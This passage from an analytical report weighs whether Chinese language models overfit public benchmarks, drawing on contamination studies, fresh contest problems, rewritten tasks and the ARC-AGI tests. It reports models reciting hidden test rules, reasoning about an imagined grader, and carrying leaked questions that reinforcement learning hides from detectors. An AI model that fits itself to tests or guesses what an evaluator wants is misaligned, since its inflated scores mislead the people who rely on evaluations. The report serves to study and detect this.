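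Qin and colleagues repeated the check on Terminal-Bench 4.0. While solving tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated an apparent hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for K3. They also wrote the start of each model's reasoning to get the model to list its instructions. K3.1 Pro's list included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3's did on 6. In one task, which was to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the tests check, although there are none in the instructions.

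A model could guess some of these rules, such as the conventional vocal ranges of choirs, and an automated judge decided what counted as a hidden rule. But K3 was much less likely to produce such rules on the same tasks, and guessing does not easily explain why K3.1 followed a rule that the task file contradicted. The rules probably came from Kimi's later training. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share a base and that K3.1 Pro received substantially more reinforcement learning. Training on the benchmark's own tasks or on close copies could have taught it the rules.

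Even K3 showed signs of intensive training on graded tasks. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes 2,544 attempts at biology tasks in which K3 repeatedly reasoned about a "grader", even when there was none. LatchBio had not noticed this habit in any other model. The habit suggests that K3 had learned to work out what an evaluator wants, which it could have done without seeing any leaked questions.

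The effect on Kimi's score is uncertain. Maier gives Moonshot's own result on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as 65.7%. If K3.1 Pro had failed every task on which its output openly stated a hidden rule (14% of the total), its score would have been about 51%. That assumption is extreme, because it might have passed many of those tasks without the rules. On the other hand, the longer lists it produced when prompted suggest that it had learned more rules than appeared in its output while working.

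US models have shown a similar symptom. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that should have been almost impossible, because their tests required things that the instructions left out. In one task, GPT-5.2's reasoning included an unstated parameter and roughly which version of the Django web software had introduced it. That information was in Django's public release notes, whereas Kimi's rules came from the tests. Qin and colleagues ran their Terminal-Bench check only on Kimi models, so there is no US rate to compare with Kimi's.

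### Rewritten and altered problems

A model that can recite a test question has seen it before, but estimating how far Chinese models lag requires knowing how much that exposure raised their scores. Comparing their scores on an old benchmark with their scores on new, matching problems measures this more directly.

The best-matched example is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues built it at the data company Scale AI and described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Human writers saw three GSM8K examples at a time and wrote problems with the same number of steps, without using language models. Other people then solved each problem independently, and Scale discarded any problem on which their answers disagreed. The researchers then selected problems so that the sizes of the answers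 matched those in GSM8K.

The new test was checked against GSM8K in three ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, language models that either predate GSM8K or have no known exposure to it, scored about the same on both tests.

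The worst models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models scored lower on the new test at almost every size. Yi, a Chinese family from 01.AI, showed the same pattern to a lesser extent, as did Google's Gemma and Meta's CodeLlama. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Overfitting to the older test was therefore common in 2024 among smaller models from several countries, not just China.

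Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops on the new problems (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorisation was probably one cause among several. An overfitted model could still solve many new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model 25 times its size.

Mistral Large, Mistral's strongest model, was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues doubted that Mistral had filtered the data for that model alone, and thought it more likely that a strong enough model can solve school problems whether or not it has seen them. If so, leaked questions add little to a leading model's score on easy tests and more on tests that are hard for it. Ceiling effects could also explain the pattern. Evaluators can't use GSM1k to settle the question for current models,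 because Scale promised to publish it by June 2025 at the latest and they can no longer assume that models haven't seen it.

In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo applied a similar idea to coding agents with MaxxBench. They altered 89 tasks from DeepSWE, which, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, tests whether agents can add features to software. Some changes were small, such as requiring lowercase filenames, and the Los updated the solutions and tests to match. They reported sharp falls for many agents. Qin and colleagues then repeated the comparison with two Chinese models:

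| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 0.63 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 0.89 |

Both drops are large, but this replication has no US model, so it can't measure any extra loss relative to US models. It is also unclear how much of the drop is due to overfitting. An added requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong, and an altered task may be harder even for a model that has never seen the original. GSM1k's makers used human solvers and older models to test whether their new questions were harder. Testing a US agent that matched Kimi on the original 89 tasks would provide the missing comparison.

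### Why detection can fail

Developers usually try to remove test questions before training. The standard method deletes any training text that shares too many n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) with a benchmark. Outsiders could run the same check if they had the training data, but developers of open-weight models rarely publish it. One exception is the K2-Horizon family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists 21.6 terabytes of published training data alongside the models' weights.

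A search for shared wording can miss a paraphrased question, because it may have few n-grams in common with the original. A completion test that requires an exact match would miss it too. Yet leaked paraphrases can raise scores as much as exact copies. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) showed this in *When Benchmarks Leak* by deliberately contaminating small models. A Mistral model whose training included leaked MMLU questions three times each scored 44 points higher than a clean version, and the gain was the same when the leaked and tested questions were paraphrases of each other. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the gains were 69 points for exact copies and 72 for paraphrases.

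Chai and colleagues also trained the model on one part of a benchmark and tested it on another. Its score rose 7 points on MMLU but 59 on TruthfulQA, so familiarity with a test's style can raise scores a lot on some benchmarks. Rewriting TruthfulQA in the same style would not expose this kind of gain, because the model would do well on the new questions too.

Reinforcement learning can hide contamination even when the leaked questions are exact copies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, took half the questions from each of six mathematics and science benchmarks. They added these, with worked solutions from a stronger model, to the training data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then briefly trained the models with reinforcement learning and tried to identify the leaked half with ten published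 detection methods.

Each detection method's score is how often it ranks a random leaked question above a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. Before reinforcement learning, three of the simpler methods scored about 73% on the Qwen model, and the best method, which assumes knowledge of what the training data looks like, scored 89%. Reinforcement learning lowered the methods' scores on the Qwen model, and longer training lowered them further. Most of the methods look for questions to which a model assigns unusually high probability, and this training made leaked and clean questions look more alike.

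The higher scores largely remained. The table gives the average over the six benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions, no leaked questions | 38.4% | 33.3% |
| Worked solutions, with leaked questions | 47.2% | 40.7% |
| No leaked questions, then clean reinforcement learning | 40.5% | 35.4% |
| With leaked questions, then clean reinforcement learning | 45.6% | 41.7% |

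Contamination added 8.8 points to the Qwen model's score at first and still accounted for 5.0 points after reinforcement learning on clean questions. For the Llama model, the figures were 7.4 and 6.3. In log-odds, the four gains range from about 0.2 to 0.36, close to the 0.3 used earlier as an example of a difference large enough to matter. They are only a rough guide to leading models, because the two tested models are small and two of the six benchmarks have only 30 questions each. To produce an extra loss of this size, a Chinese developer would also have to leak about half the test into its training data while its US competitor leaked none.

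The effect of leaked questions also depends on when they enter training and whether they come with worked solutions. Adding them only during reinforcement learning, without worked solutions, made no significant difference to the Qwen model's score after a short run. Adding them with worked solutions as the last training step, to a model that could already reason well, raised scores greatly. Most detectors then did little better than chance at identifying the leaked questions, because the model had also become more confident on similar questions it had never seen.

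## Recent contest problems and newly collected coding tasks

Yearly mathematics and science contests and daily bug reports give evaluators fresh questions, and several groups have tested both US and Chinese models on them. In the best-known comparison, Chinese models' scores appear to fall twice as much as Western models' between two years of an American school contest, but the result depends heavily on who ran the tests. On the science olympiads of July 2026, Chinese models' scores fall almost no further than Western models' on average. On new coding tasks from early 2026, they do fall somewhat further, mainly because of one Chinese model.

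### Dating a problem and matching its difficulty

A problem published after a model's training cutoff, the date of the newest material in its training data, was probably not used to train it. But developers often add newer material in later stages of training, and some never publish a cutoff. The model's release date is more reliable, since nothing published later can have been in its training data.

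Release dates are more reliable for open-weight models, because a downloaded file doesn't change, while a company can update a closed model without changing its name. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) limits this risk by testing models within hours or days of a contest. The platform, run by ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests each model four times on every question and flags models released after the contest.

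A new problem can also resemble an old one. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and found similar versions of eight, most of them among the easier problems. The first problem asks in which number bases 17 divides 97. This is the same as asking when b + 7 divides 9b + 7, which a Quora user had already asked. Only one of the 30 problems from the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) had such a match.

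To compare two years of a contest, evaluators also need to know whether one was harder. Balunovic and colleagues used human results, assuming that the score needed to reach a given percentile falls when the exam is harder. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than their 2025 scores and the human results would predict. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points higher than predicted. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, probably because fewer developers train on that contest. The researchers concluded that most leading models had AIME 2024 problems in their training data, and did not single out Chinese models.

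Human results are an imperfect guide to how hard a contest is for models. Across the 2025 contests, the models averaged 69% on number theory but 49% on combinatorics, so a contest with more combinatorics would lower their scores even if it were no harder for people. A change in the mix of topics matters less when comparing US and Chinese models, since both are tested on the same problems.

### The AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 comparison

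In late 2025, the researcher Gavin Leech compared 19 models' scores on the two exams, using figures he attributed to Artificial Analysis. People scored about 4% better on the 2025 exam, so it was apparently no harder than the 2024 one. The seven Chinese models scored an average of 21% lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, and the twelve Western models scored 10% lower (p = 0.09). The average drops were 13.7 and 4.5 points, respectively. The last column below converts each drop to log-odds.

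| Model | Reasoning model? | 2024 | 2025 | Relative fall | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chinese** | | | | | |
| Kimi K2 | No | 69.3 | 57.0 | 18% | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2-Instruct | No | 69.6 | 49.5 | 29% | 0.85 |
| MiniMax-M1 80k | Yes | 84.7 | 61.0 | 28% | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 39.2 | 26.0 | 34% | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | No | 52.0 | 41.0 | 21% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Yes | 89.3 | 76.0 | 15% | 0.97 |
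| Qwen3 235B | Yes | 84.0 | 82.0 | 2% | 0.14 |
| **Western** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 88.7 | 87.7 | 1% | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 82.3 | 73.3 | 11% | 0.53 |
| Claude 4 Opus | Yes | 75.7 | 73.3 | 3% | 0.13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Probably | 61.3 | 56.3 | 8% | 0.21 |
| o1 | Yes | 74.4 | 71.5 | 4% | 0.15 |
| o3 | Yes | 90.3 | 88.3 | 2% | 0.21 |
| o4-mini (high) | Yes | 94.0 | 90.7 | 4% | 0.47 |
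| Grok 4 | Yes | 94.3 | 92.7 | 2% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 43.7 | 34.7 | 21% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o (Nov 2024) | No | 15.0 | 6.0 | 60% | 1.02 |
| Nova Premier | No | 17.0 | 17.3 | −2% | −0.02 |
| Magistral Medium | Yes | 73.6 | 64.9 | 12% | 0.41 |

Individual models affect the averages a good deal. GPT-4o's fall from 15 to 6 accounts for almost half of the Western average loss. The other eleven models lose only 6% on average, so excluding GPT-4o widens the difference between the groups. Magistral comes from the French company Mistral, so it doesn't belong in a comparison with the US. Among the Chinese models, Qwen3 lost almost nothing. The two Kimi K2 rows are probably the same model measured twice, and their 2025 scores differ by 7.5 points.

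Leech repeated the comparison with two other sets of scores. In figures from GAIR, Chinese models' scores fell by 19.4% and Western models' by 15.6%. In figures from the testing company Vals AI, they fell by 11.2% and 10.8%, respectively. He discounted both sets because they included many weak models. When he limited his main comparison to the top models, the difference between the two groups was 9 percentage points instead of 11.

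Most of these models came out after the February 2025 exam, so they could have trained on its questions, which would make their drops smaller. Only DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o1 came out before it. DeepSeek-V3's fall of 0.61 in log-odds is close to the average of 0.58 for the two US models, but three models are too few to draw a conclusion from.

Reasoning and non-reasoning models should also be compared separately, because four of the seven Chinese models are non-reasoning, compared with three of the eleven US models. Among non-reasoning models, the Chinese ones fell by an average of 0.61 and the US ones by 0.46. Among reasoning models, the Chinese ones fell by an average of 0.79 and the US ones by 0.26. The apparent extra loss for Chinese reasoning models is therefore about 0.5, larger than the 0.38 gap between Chinese and US models when both types are included. In relative terms, Chinese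 reasoning models lost 15% and US ones 4%.

The larger figure is based on three Chinese models, two of which had steep drops in score. Averaging by company gives three Chinese labs and four US ones. Of the 35 ways to assign the country labels to those seven labs, 5 (14%) produce a difference at least this large.

DeepSeek-R1-0528's result is also in doubt. It scored 76% on AIME 2025 in Leech's table but 89.2% on MathArena, almost the same as its 2024 score. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 41% in Leech's table and 50% on MathArena. For most of the US reasoning models, the two sources are within about four points of each other. MathArena did not test MiniMax-M1. If MathArena's 2025 scores replace Leech's, R1-0528 and Qwen3 drop by an average of 1.7 points from 2024 to 2025, and the eight US reasoning models drop by 3.9. Mixing two evaluators' scores is risky, so this reversal is not evidence that US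 models overfit more, but it does mean that the AIME comparison can't support a correction to the lag.

### Models that tie on AIME

MathArena's 2025 results cover four final-answer contests: AIME, HMMT, Brown University's BRUMO and Carnegie Mellon's CMIMC. AIME is the best known, so a model trained heavily on AIME-style problems should do less well on the other three. Most of the models below came out after all four contests, so the comparison tests whether success on a famous contest carries over to less famous ones. Each row contains models with the same AIME 2025 score.

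| AIME 2025 | Chinese model | Average on other three | US models | Average on other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91.7% | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 87.1% | o4-mini (high) | 84.5% |
| 90.8% | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.7% | Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast | 90.2%, 90.5% |
| 89.2% | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 79.5% | o3 (high), GPT-OSS-20B | 84.0%, 77.5% |

On average, the DeepSeek models trailed the US models they were matched with by about one point, well within the margin of error for such short contests. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 did worse. It scored 93.3% on AIME, second only to GPT-5, but averaged 80.4% on the other three contests, below o4-mini.

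GLM-4.5's result could reflect overfitting to AIME, but pairs of US models differ just as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini both scored 87.5% on AIME, but Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 76.9% on the other contests and GPT-5-mini averaged 87.4%. Because US models vary this much, one Chinese model's weak results are little evidence about Chinese models in general.

### The 2026 contests

Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), gives scores on the first half of AIME 2026. GLM-4.7 scored 92.9%, DeepSeek-V3.2 92.7% and Kimi K2.5 92.5%, compared with 93.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 90.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. All five models were released before the exam took place in February, and the Chinese models' scores clearly did not collapse on the fresh questions. But Z.ai ran the comparison, the half-exam has only 15 questions, and scores this high leave little room for differences to appear.

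By May, GPT-5.5 was scoring 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an update from the MathArena team. The team considers these contests no longer useful for comparing leading models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, lists GLM-5.2 at 99.2% on AIME 2026 and has no AIME scores for GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A new AIME would therefore provide problems the models had not trained on, but it would be almost useless for measuring whether one current leader's score drops more than another's on new problems.

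MathArena has added harder tests. USAMO, the US olympiad for school students, requires full proofs. ArXivMath takes questions from the abstracts of recent research papers and has a new edition each month. The first column below shows the average score on final-answer contests.

| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 | ArXivMath, January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 74.1% |
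| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 59.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 56.2% |

*Beyond Benchmarks* concludes that open models trail closed ones by more on proofs and on some research tasks than on final-answer contests. The gap between open models and GPT-5.5 on USAMO clearly supports this, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly below Claude Opus 4.6 on final-answer contests and well above it on USAMO. Proofs also require a different skill from final-answer problems, and USAMO has only six problems, which the MathArena team considers too few to compare models reliably.

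ArXivMath is closer to the final-answer contests because its answers are also numbers or formulas, though the mathematics is more advanced. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro shrinks from 1.33 in log-odds on the contests to 0.65 on ArXivMath. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro shrinks in almost the same proportion, from 0.69 to 0.37. The gaps between models therefore seem to be smaller on ArXivMath in general, and after allowing for that, DeepSeek does no worse there than on the contests.

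The test setup can change scores by more than any of these differences. MathArena also uses new problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, and at first allowed models 20 tool calls per problem. When it raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. The change affected closed models less because they had kept more closely to the original limit.

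### Science olympiads before and after release

The most useful recent comparison is *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a project based mainly at Chinese universities. The researchers tested six US and eight Chinese models on the International Physics and Chemistry Olympiads of July 2025 and July 2026. All fourteen models came out between December 2025 and May 2026, before the 2026 contests but late enough that developers could have trained on the 2025 problems and official solutions.

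The table gives the average share of available marks. For GPT-5.5's chemistry result in 2026, the calculation uses its average over five runs.

| Contest | US models, 2025 | Chinese models, 2025 | US models, 2026 | Chinese models, 2026 | Extra loss for Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 81.3% | 74.4% | 91.8% | 89.5% | −0.13 |
| Chemistry | 70.5% | 58.9% | 81.2% | 70.1% | 0.10 |

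Both the Chinese and US models did better in 2026, so the later exams were probably easier for them. The US lead shrank slightly in physics and grew slightly in chemistry, so the additional ground Chinese models lost to US models was close to zero on average. Physics is the weaker test because six models, three from each country, scored 29.75 out of 30 in 2026.

In chemistry, GPT-5.5 rose from eleventh place on the 2025 exam to the top two in 2026. Excluding GPT-5.5 would change the extra loss from 0.10 to −0.14. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from tenth to sixth, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fourth to ninth. The rankings show no general fall of Chinese models on the newer problems.

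However, Zhao and colleagues changed their procedure between the two years. They gave every model the 2025 problems as text. In 2026, they gave the original pages to the eight models that accept images and written descriptions to the other six. These eight probably included all the US models. In a separate experiment, images raised chemistry scores by about five points compared with descriptions, so the change may have favoured US models in 2026 and made the extra loss in chemistry look too large. A Gemini model graded the 2026 answers.

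Zhao and colleagues don't treat the 2026 contests as strictly clean, because they didn't know the models' training cutoffs and couldn't confirm exactly which versions they had tested. The contests are still the closest thing to matched old and new tests for 2026 models from both countries, and the results show no sign of a large extra drop in science for the Chinese models.

### New coding tasks

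LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, sorts programming-contest problems by publication date. It provided one of the earliest warnings of overfitting in a Chinese developer's models. DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems that the website LeetCode published after around the time of the models' 2023 release, which suggested that their training data included the older problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o showed a similar drop after its own cutoff. Those models are long obsolete, and the finding is weak evidence about DeepSeek's current ones. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) used olympiad medallists to judge how models handle competitive programming.

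*SWE-rebench* (2025) applies the same idea to software repair. An automated system collects recent bug reports from GitHub, and each model tries to fix the bugs using the same simple agent program and prompts. This makes its results useful to compare with those on SWE-bench Verified, the older public set of 500 bugs.

The next table compares scores on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-rebench. The SWE-bench Verified scores come from a leaderboard chart that Willison described. The SWE-rebench scores for the February 2026 round, on 57 new tasks, come from AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*. The January scores, on 48 tasks, come from AI-Radar and from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*.

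| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks, January | New tasks, February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 43.8% | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 39.6% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8% | 47.1% | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4% | 37.9% | – |

On the January tasks, the three Chinese models took the bottom three of seven places. MiniMax M2.5 fell from second to sixth, and GLM-5 fell from a tie for fourth to fifth. One US model, Claude Opus 4.5, also fell, from first to fourth. The Chinese models' average extra loss was about 0.29 in log-odds, close to the example threshold of 0.3. In February, with two models from each country, it was about 0.26.

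MiniMax M2.5 accounts for most of this. It practically tied with Claude Opus 4.6 on the public test, then trailed it by 12 points in January and 11 in February. If we use Miller's illustrative values and assume five runs per new task and no overlap between the rounds, the 95% interval for the growth in the gap is roughly 2 to 22 points. That is reasonable evidence of an extra loss for MiniMax, although picking out the worst case afterwards makes such a loss easier to find.

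GLM-5 tied with GPT-5.2 on the public test but trailed it by 9 points in the January round and by less than 2 in the February round. Over both rounds, the interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 15 points, which is too wide to show whether GLM-5's score dropped more than GPT-5.2's.

Changes to the test may explain part of GLM-5's recovery. According to AI Productivity, the February round dropped the limit of 80 steps per task and removed worked demonstrations from the prompt. If GLM-5 had been running out of steps, its January score would have understated its ability. GPT-5.2's scores on the two benchmarks are less directly comparable because it ran at high reasoning on SWE-bench Verified and medium in the SWE-rebench figures above.

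The same comparison would no longer work with SWE-bench Verified as the public test, because newer models score too close to its ceiling. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, GLM-5.3 at 95.4% and Kimi K3 at 93.4% as of September 2026. Comparing newer coding models' public scores with their results on fresh tasks requires a harder public benchmark.

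## Private and newly built benchmarks from independent groups

Chinese models have trailed the best US models by anywhere from five weeks to more than 11 months on private and newly built tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the pattern most consistent with overfitting, matching leading US models on composite indices but scoring only about half as high as they do on two new tests of professional work. However, its predecessor, Kimi K3, came second to Claude Fable 5 on a private test of office work. Several other Chinese models did as well on ARC-AGI-2 as US models with similar scores on the older ARC-AGI-1.

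### Who has seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The model has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the necessary background as basic knowledge that children typically acquire before age four.

The ARC Prize Foundation publishes some of its puzzles and keeps two sets unpublished. It uses the fully private set, which only a few trusted parties can see, for its competition, and tests leading models on the semi-private set. Companies that receive the semi-private puzzles must agree not to keep the data, but the foundation acknowledges that some puzzles may leak over time. AI labs are among the foundation's donors, though its policy gives donors no access to unpublished puzzles.

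Chinese companies may have received the puzzles too, because ARC Prize tests open-weight models through the developer's API and uses another host only if the developer has none. But US companies have had more chances to see the puzzles, because ARC Prize has tested many more of their models.

### Kimi's rise from 12% to 60%

In March 2026, Chinese models scored far lower on ARC-AGI-2 than Claude Opus 4.6, which had already reached 69%. Kimi K2.5 scored 12%, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 about 5%, and DeepSeek V3.2 4%. By 31 July, Kimi K3 had scored 60.4%, which ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists as a record for an open-weight model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has run ARC-AGI-2 separately.

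The table shows when a US model first reached each Chinese model's score. The Chinese results from July onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The other scores and dates come from AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2*, a collection of published results that includes some companies' own figures.

| Chinese model | Release | Score | First US model at that level | US release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | 4.0% | Claude Opus 4 (8.6%) | 21 May 2025 | 6.4 months |
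| Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 11.8% | Grok 4 (16.2%) | 10 July 2025 | 6.6 months |
| GLM-5 | 11 Feb 2026 | 4.9% | Claude Opus 4 (8.6%) | 21 May 2025 | 8.7 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 60.4% | Claude Opus 4.6 (69.2%) | 5 Feb 2026 | 5.3 months |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 Sept 2026 | 72.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro (77.1%) | 19 Feb 2026 | 6.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 17 Oct 2026 | 78.1% | GPT-5.5 (85.0%) | 23 Apr 2026 | 5.8 months |

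The best Chinese score rose more than sixfold between January and October, but the lag hardly changed. The gap in March was so wide because US scores had risen from 16% in July 2025 to 69% in February 2026, a gain of 2.45 in log-odds in seven months. Kimi's rise from 12% to 60% was a gain of 2.43 in less than six months. When scores rise this fast, a 57-point gap can amount to a lag of only half a year.

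The lags at 4% and 5% are unreliable because one or two puzzles can change which US model reached each level first. Including costly high-compute modes, such as Google's Deep Think, could also make some US dates earlier.

ByteDance, however, reported in February 2026 that its closed model Seed 2.0 Pro scored 37.5%, a level US models had first reached less than three months earlier. If Seed would have scored that well on the semi-private set, the March comparison left out the strongest Chinese model on this test.

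Kimi K3 lags US models by longer on ARC-AGI-2 than on a broader index. When K3 came out in July, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it about level on the Intelligence Index with GPT-5.5, which was then 12 weeks old. On ARC-AGI-2, however, K3 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 had scored 85%. This could be because K3 was overfitted to the tests in the index, or because US developers had prepared more for ARC.

### Training for ARC-style puzzles

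Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't stop developers from training models on similar ones. ARC Prize (2025) concluded in December that models were probably overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 because the published and secret puzzles are so alike. It could not tell whether the overfitting was deliberate.

The foundation's example was an American model, Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation's test program presents the grids as arrays of numbers and mentions neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the correct ARC colours. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC scores for new models that year, so they had a reason to prepare for the benchmark.

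If US developers prepared earlier, the gap in early 2026 overstated their lead in general reasoning. If Moonshot then began preparing too, Kimi K3's rise overstates how much its reasoning improved. Its reasoning probably did improve somewhat, since K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with one trillion for the K2 models.

Comparing a model's scores on the public and semi-private puzzles can reveal whether it has memorised the public ones. Kimi K3 solved about 55% of the 120 public puzzles and scored 60.4% on the semi-private set. ARC Prize considers the two sets closely matched in difficulty, and a five-point difference could be due to chance with sets of this size. K3 therefore shows no drop on the puzzles that Moonshot could not download. It could show a loss relative to comparable US models only if those models scored clearly higher on the semi-private set than on the public one.

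This check has two weaknesses. Practice on ARC-style puzzles would raise both scores, and so would a leak of the semi-private set. ARC Prize tracks the difference between the two sets over time because a shrinking gap may indicate such a leak.

### Models that tie on the older ARC test

ARC-AGI-1 uses a puzzle format from 2019, so developers have had longer to train for it than for the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. If Chinese models had been fitted more closely to the older test than US models, they should do worse on ARC-AGI-2 than US models with the same ARC-AGI-1 score. The next table groups models from ARC Prize's list for June to November 2026 by ARC-AGI-1 score.

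| ARC-AGI-1 score | Chinese models' ARC-AGI-2 scores | US models' ARC-AGI-2 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 87.2–88.5% | Qwen3.8-27B 42.4% | Grok 4.5 52.6%, Mercury 3 Preview 61.8%, Grok 4.6 67.1% |
| 89.0–91.2% | DeepSeek V4 Pro 61.3%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 61.4%, GLM-5.3-Flash 65.8% | Muse Spark Open 57.5%, GPT-5.6 Luna 59.6%, Gemini 3.6 Flash 60.4%, Claude Haiku 5.5 61.3%, Grok 4.7 61.4% |
| 94.5–96.5% | Kimi K3 60.4%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 72.9% (October version 78.1%) | Inkling 2 Small 81.7%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 83.9%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 84.6% |

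In the middle row, the Chinese models average 63% on ARC-AGI-2 and the US models 60%. The Chinese models trail in the other two rows, but the first row has only one Chinese model. In the last row, the US models also scored one or two points higher on ARC-AGI-1, which is a meaningful difference so close to the maximum score. Kimi K3 may have fitted the older ARC-AGI-1 more closely than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had the same score on that test but scored 12 points higher on ARC-AGI-2. The other Chinese models, apart from the small Qwen, show little sign of this.

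### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, launched in early 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games in which the model has to explore and work out the goal. Leading US models barely scored at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in July, and several US models were above 95% by November. The best Chinese result is 5.8%, from the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

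DeepSeek was therefore more than 90 points behind the leader when that version came out, but only about three months behind GPT-5.6, the first US model on the list to pass 5.8%. Its ARC-AGI-3 score also wasn't clearly low for a model with 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2. Of two models that scored slightly higher on ARC-AGI-2, Inkling 2 Small, from the US company Thinking Machines, scored only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%.

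These scores are hard to compare because the test setups differ. ARC Prize uses a standard setup and another that includes each company's own tools for managing long conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's claim that its model beat Claude Opus 5's score of 30% when run with OpenAI's latest API and two extra settings. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted such settings as long as they were available to all customers and the company had not developed them for the test. A Chinese model running without similar tools may look weaker than it is.

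### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access

OpenAI paid for the original set of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hard mathematics test, and, unlike its American and Chinese competitors, received most of the problems and solutions.

Even without training a model on any FrontierMath problems, OpenAI could use them to decide which training methods to keep, which might raise its scores on FrontierMath more than on equally hard new problems. If this raised an OpenAI model's score from 30% to 35%, it would add 0.23 in log-odds to a Chinese model's apparent extra loss, even if neither side had overfitted to public tests.

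Evaluators can run a fairer test than comparing a model such as Kimi K3 with GPT-5.2 Pro on the whole set. They can compare Chinese models with Anthropic's or Google's, or use only the problems whose solutions Epoch withheld from OpenAI.

### WeirdML, METR's time horizons and SimpleBench

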